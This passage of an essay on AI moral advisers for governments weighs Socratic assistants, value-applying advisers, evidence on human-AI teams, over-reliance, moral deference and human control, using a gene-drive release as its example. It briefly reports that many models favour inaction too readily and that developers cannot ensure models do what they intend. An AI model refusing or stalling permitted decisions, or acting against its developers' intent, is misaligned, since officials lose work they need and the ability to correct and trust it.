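A government could also start at the top and move down, much as Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley want government advisers to take on more work in stages.

### A questioner that gives no verdict

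*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes a machine that helps people reason without telling them what to conclude. The user always suggests the first solution and makes the final decision. In between, the machine checks the user's facts, asks what vague words mean, points out logical mistakes, and compares the user's view with the main ethical theories and with common opinion. It also warns users who are tired or hungry that they may be judging badly. After the user decides, the machine helps them carry out the decision.

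If the minister said the neighbours would surely consent, the assistant might ask for evidence. It might also ask whether "consent" means a signature from the neighbouring government or the agreement of villages near the border.

The best argument for an AI that asks people questions and withholds its own opinion is that they should still reason better after they stop using it. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI can improve people morally more than human teaching does only if it strengthens their ability to decide for themselves. This is plausible, but it is a philosophical argument, not an experimental result. According to Nautilus, nobody had developed the assistant commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara about it. Anyone can try a rough version by instructing a chatbot to behave this way.

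Lara and Deckers want the assistant to favour no particular values. That seems very hard to achieve, because the minister will probably reach a different conclusion if the assistant's first question is about malaria deaths rather than consent.

### An adviser that applies the user's own values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from the fact that people often fail by their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may throw a cup into the wrong bin because they don't know what it is made of. Governments fail in similar ways. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not.

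The proposed adviser would ask users what they consider right in various situations and work out rules from their answers. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well they fit those rules. It would phrase its advice as "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Asking people directly seems sensible because the models Ashkinaze and colleagues tested were poor at inferring values from past choices.

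This arrangement saves people a lot of work and lets those with different moral views use the same technology. Lara and Deckers object that users do very little once they have chosen their values, so users might decide no better than before if the machine broke down. They also think it would rarely lead users to question those values. Giubilini and Savulescu are more hopeful that an adviser that suggests ethical considerations could help its users develop morally.

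The objection doesn't seem to apply to throwing away a cup, since nobody needs moral growth from every such decision. It does seem right for the minister, because a minister who gives no weight to foreigners could get perfectly consistent advice to ignore neighbouring countries.

### Defaults and handing over the decision

If an AI system's choices stand by default, people can concentrate on the ones that look wrong. Say the system makes 1,000 routine choices between two options, such as whether to survey a village this month, and gets 100 of them wrong. If officials override 60 choices and are right about 40, the number of errors falls to 80. If they are right about only 20, it rises to 120. When all errors are equally serious, overriding helps only if officials are right more than half the time they override.

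Officials may also be afraid to override the system. Lara and Deckers point out that the freedom to disobey means little if the system labels every deviation immoral. An official who cancels a trial the system recommended will probably get more blame for a bad result than one who lets it go ahead.

Licon (2025) offers one argument for letting AI judge rather than only advise in *Synthetic Socrates and the Philosophers of the Future*, a runner-up in the AI Impacts competition. Many philosophers say they want to discover deep truths, such as what is right and wrong, and people have handed tasks to those better equipped for them for thousands of years. Licon expects artificial philosophers eventually to surpass the best human ones in many respects, so philosophers who care about truth have a reason to help build them. Saad, one of the competition's judges, told AI Impacts he would be delighted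 if more academic philosophers engaged with this idea.

The argument applies only to people who do philosophy to find truths. In an interview with Stairs (2024) in *Synthetic Socrates?*, Licon says he does philosophy for fun and doesn't mind if a machine does it better. When Stairs asks how anyone would know that an AI had solved the problem of free will, Licon replies that people might judge its arguments as they judge other philosophers'. If the question proved too hard to answer, that might be a reason to doubt that philosophy is about accumulating truths.

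A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It lists old disputes, such as free will against determinism, and observes that the same theories keep returning after philosophers have supposedly refuted them. These disputes may still have true answers, and an AI could find one and convince nobody. But if the ministry has no way to tell whether the AI has found the truth, it can't hand over a decision on the grounds that the AI will find it.

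A more practical argument is that human review may be too slow or too unreliable to help. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the ministry needs about 21 full-time reviewers. Suppose 50 of the recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 15 of them but also reject 2% of the 950 good ones will leave 54 errors instead of 50. Review might still be worthwhile if the 15 include the most dangerous mistakes.

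Lara and Deckers give five reasons not to let a machine make moral decisions:

- People disagree about which moral theory it should follow.
- Its designers may make mistakes.
- It isn't a moral agent.
- It would stop moral progress.
- People would lose their own moral abilities.

Part of the third reason looks dated. Lara and Deckers imagine Geoff, who eats mussels and finds similar-looking animals on a beach. If one of them spoke to him as he was about to boil it, he might change his mind. They think a computer would go on treating it as a mussel, because computers have no more moral sensitivity than a deckchair. A current language model would surely notice that the animal had spoken. The model may not feel anything in response, but noticing such facts could often be enough for a decision-maker to do well.

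Johnson and colleagues worry about moral progress, as does Sparks, and this worry seems more serious. If a system enforced today's majority opinion, people who disagreed would have less chance to show that another way was possible.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Licon suggests to Stairs that AI might make human philosophers better and mentions that teams of people and computers sometimes win at chess. Combining human and machine judgment is the most natural compromise, and we now have a lot of evidence on how well it works.

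Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They compared each team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Their measure, Hedges' $g$, is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{team}} - \max(\bar{y}_{\text{human}}, \bar{y}_{\text{AI}})}{s}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is an average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Teams did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of the two ($g = -0.23$).

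It mattered greatly who was better to begin with. Teams beat both members when the person was the stronger one ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger ($g = -0.54$). One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
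| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, which is the usual plan for AI advisers. If AI advisers become better than ministers at a kind of decision, letting ministers make the final decision may therefore lead to worse results.

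*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, so the teams' disadvantage might have been fading. A much larger update makes that less likely. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g = -0.35$). If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure means the average team would score below about 64% of the results from the better one alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

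Individual studies vary a lot in whether combining people and AI helps. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a standard formula and a language model's help did about 10% better than people with only the formula or the model with the formula, whichever did better. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that adding the best human's predictions about new ventures to the best model's brought no improvement. That study only combined finished predictions, so people and AI might have done better if they had discussed the ventures first.

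Dividing the work between people and AI seems more promising than having both do all of it. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though something else about those experiments could explain the correlation. For the gene drive, the AI could estimate how far the mosquitoes will spread, while the minister and parliament decide whether the neighbours must agree. But all this evidence comes from tasks with a measurable result. It offers little guidance on who should decide about consent, because nobody can score the minister and the AI on that question.

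### Over-reliance and loss of skill

People often follow an AI system when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. So improving an AI adviser can make its users worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

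Over-reliance might also weaken people's skills. Lara and Deckers cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral decisions to machines lose confidence in making their own. The experiments on human-AI teams can't confirm this. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills.

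Some loss of skill can be worth accepting. Suppose the minister makes the right choice 70% of the time alone and the adviser 85%. After years of following the adviser, the minister would be right only 60% of the time without it. Even if the adviser were unavailable for one decision in ten, the minister would still be right 82.5% of the time. But this assumes the adviser stays as good. If it gets worse, or starts to serve someone else's interests, a minister who has lost the skill may not notice.

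### What kind of adviser people choose

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how agreement affects people's choice of AI adviser. In November 2026, 121 people in Britain and the United States filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

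Each person saw three AI advisers. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, the first recommended going to the party because it would show the friend that they cared. The second also recommended going, but because it would improve their reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend includes not exhausting oneself. When Park and colleagues asked which adviser people would consult, they chose the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%.

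Park and colleagues see this as a sign that people like alternatives based on values they share, but the evidence that shared values mattered is weak. Two of the three advisers recommended the party, so people who wanted that advice split their choices between them. If nobody cared about the reasons and 60% of choices favoured the party, those two advisers would get about 30% each and the third about 40%, which is almost exactly what happened. The direct comparison between the two advisers that recommended the party also found no significant difference. A fourth adviser, with the other decision and the other reasons, would have shown whether shared values mattered.

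The questionnaire may also have been a poor measure of what people would decide. Someone can value kindness above achievement and still think they should prepare for the presentation.

The clearest result is that people were more willing to consult an adviser than to let it act for them. Park and colleagues described six new tasks, including screening job candidates and dividing a charitable donation. People chose no adviser 12% of the time when they could only consult one, 38% when it would act for them, and 27% when it would draft a message, though the drafting involved different situations. Those who did choose an adviser for these tasks did not show the earlier preference for the one with the opposite decision.

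These choices were hypothetical, and people didn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks. Still, they were willing to let an AI act for them in 62% of cases, a high share for tasks such as rejecting job applicants or apologising to someone.

### Acting on a verdict one doesn't understand

The adviser might say that releasing the mosquitoes without the neighbours' consent would be wrong, for reasons the minister can't follow. Accepting such a verdict on trust is what philosophers call "moral deference", and they disagree about whether someone who does it can act well.

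The case for deference is that the neighbours get the same protection whether or not the minister understands why they deserve it. People already rely on experts they can't check. Media Evolution gives the example of a financial adviser who says which of two loans is cheaper. A minister who knows an approaching election is distorting their judgment arguably shows good moral sense by deferring to someone with better judgment.

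On the other side, Media Evolution notes that people rarely meet anyone they would consider an expert on morality in general. Lara and Deckers think that blindly accepting a machine's advice undermines morality, which depends on people reaching their views by reasoning. Understanding the reasons for a judgment also has practical uses. A minister who doesn't know why consent matters can't explain the delay to parliament, or see that the same issue arises when the country dams a shared river. They also won't realise that the objection no longer applies if the neighbours ask for the release themselves.

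Deference can therefore lead to the right act, but it is a poor way to run a ministry for years. It also makes more sense for an unexplained "wait", which does little harm if the delay is short, than for an unexplained "release them now", which could do permanent harm. But Lee and colleagues found that many models favour inaction too readily, so even "wait" may be less informative than it seems. In both cases, Delaney would want reasons that people can check. Checking them may be easier for the minister than it seems, because people can often recognise a good moral argument that they would never have thought of.

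### When is human control real?

On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this a core principle. Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to reach a deal in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

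Burnham was talking about AI in general, but the principle would rule out a system that grants gene drive licences with nobody able to stop it. One good reason for the principle is that voters can't remove a language model that makes a terrible decision, as they can a minister. Another is that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, as the government's AI Security Institute warned Burnham in a letter the day before he spoke. The institute added that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems (letter quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

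The usual reply is that control may be only nominal. A minister who signs every recommendation because nobody in the ministry can assess them can legally refuse but has no basis for doing so. The Institute's warning supports both this reply and the principle, because people who can't tell whether a system is doing what its developers intended will struggle to know when to overrule it.

A ministry can test whether its officials really control decisions made with AI advice. It could slip 30 deliberately bad recommendations into their ordinary work, count how many they approve, and withdraw all 30 before anyone acts on them. If officials approve 24, their review provides little protection, and the ministry should either give them more time and an independent source of information or admit that the AI is making the decisions.

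People can also keep control without reviewing each decision. Many governments set their central bank's inflation target but leave the calculations to the bank. Similarly, a parliament could decide which licences an AI system may grant, require a human vote on anything irreversible, and keep the power to switch the system off. It could realistically do so only if the ministry using the system still had enough ecologists and diplomats to manage without it.
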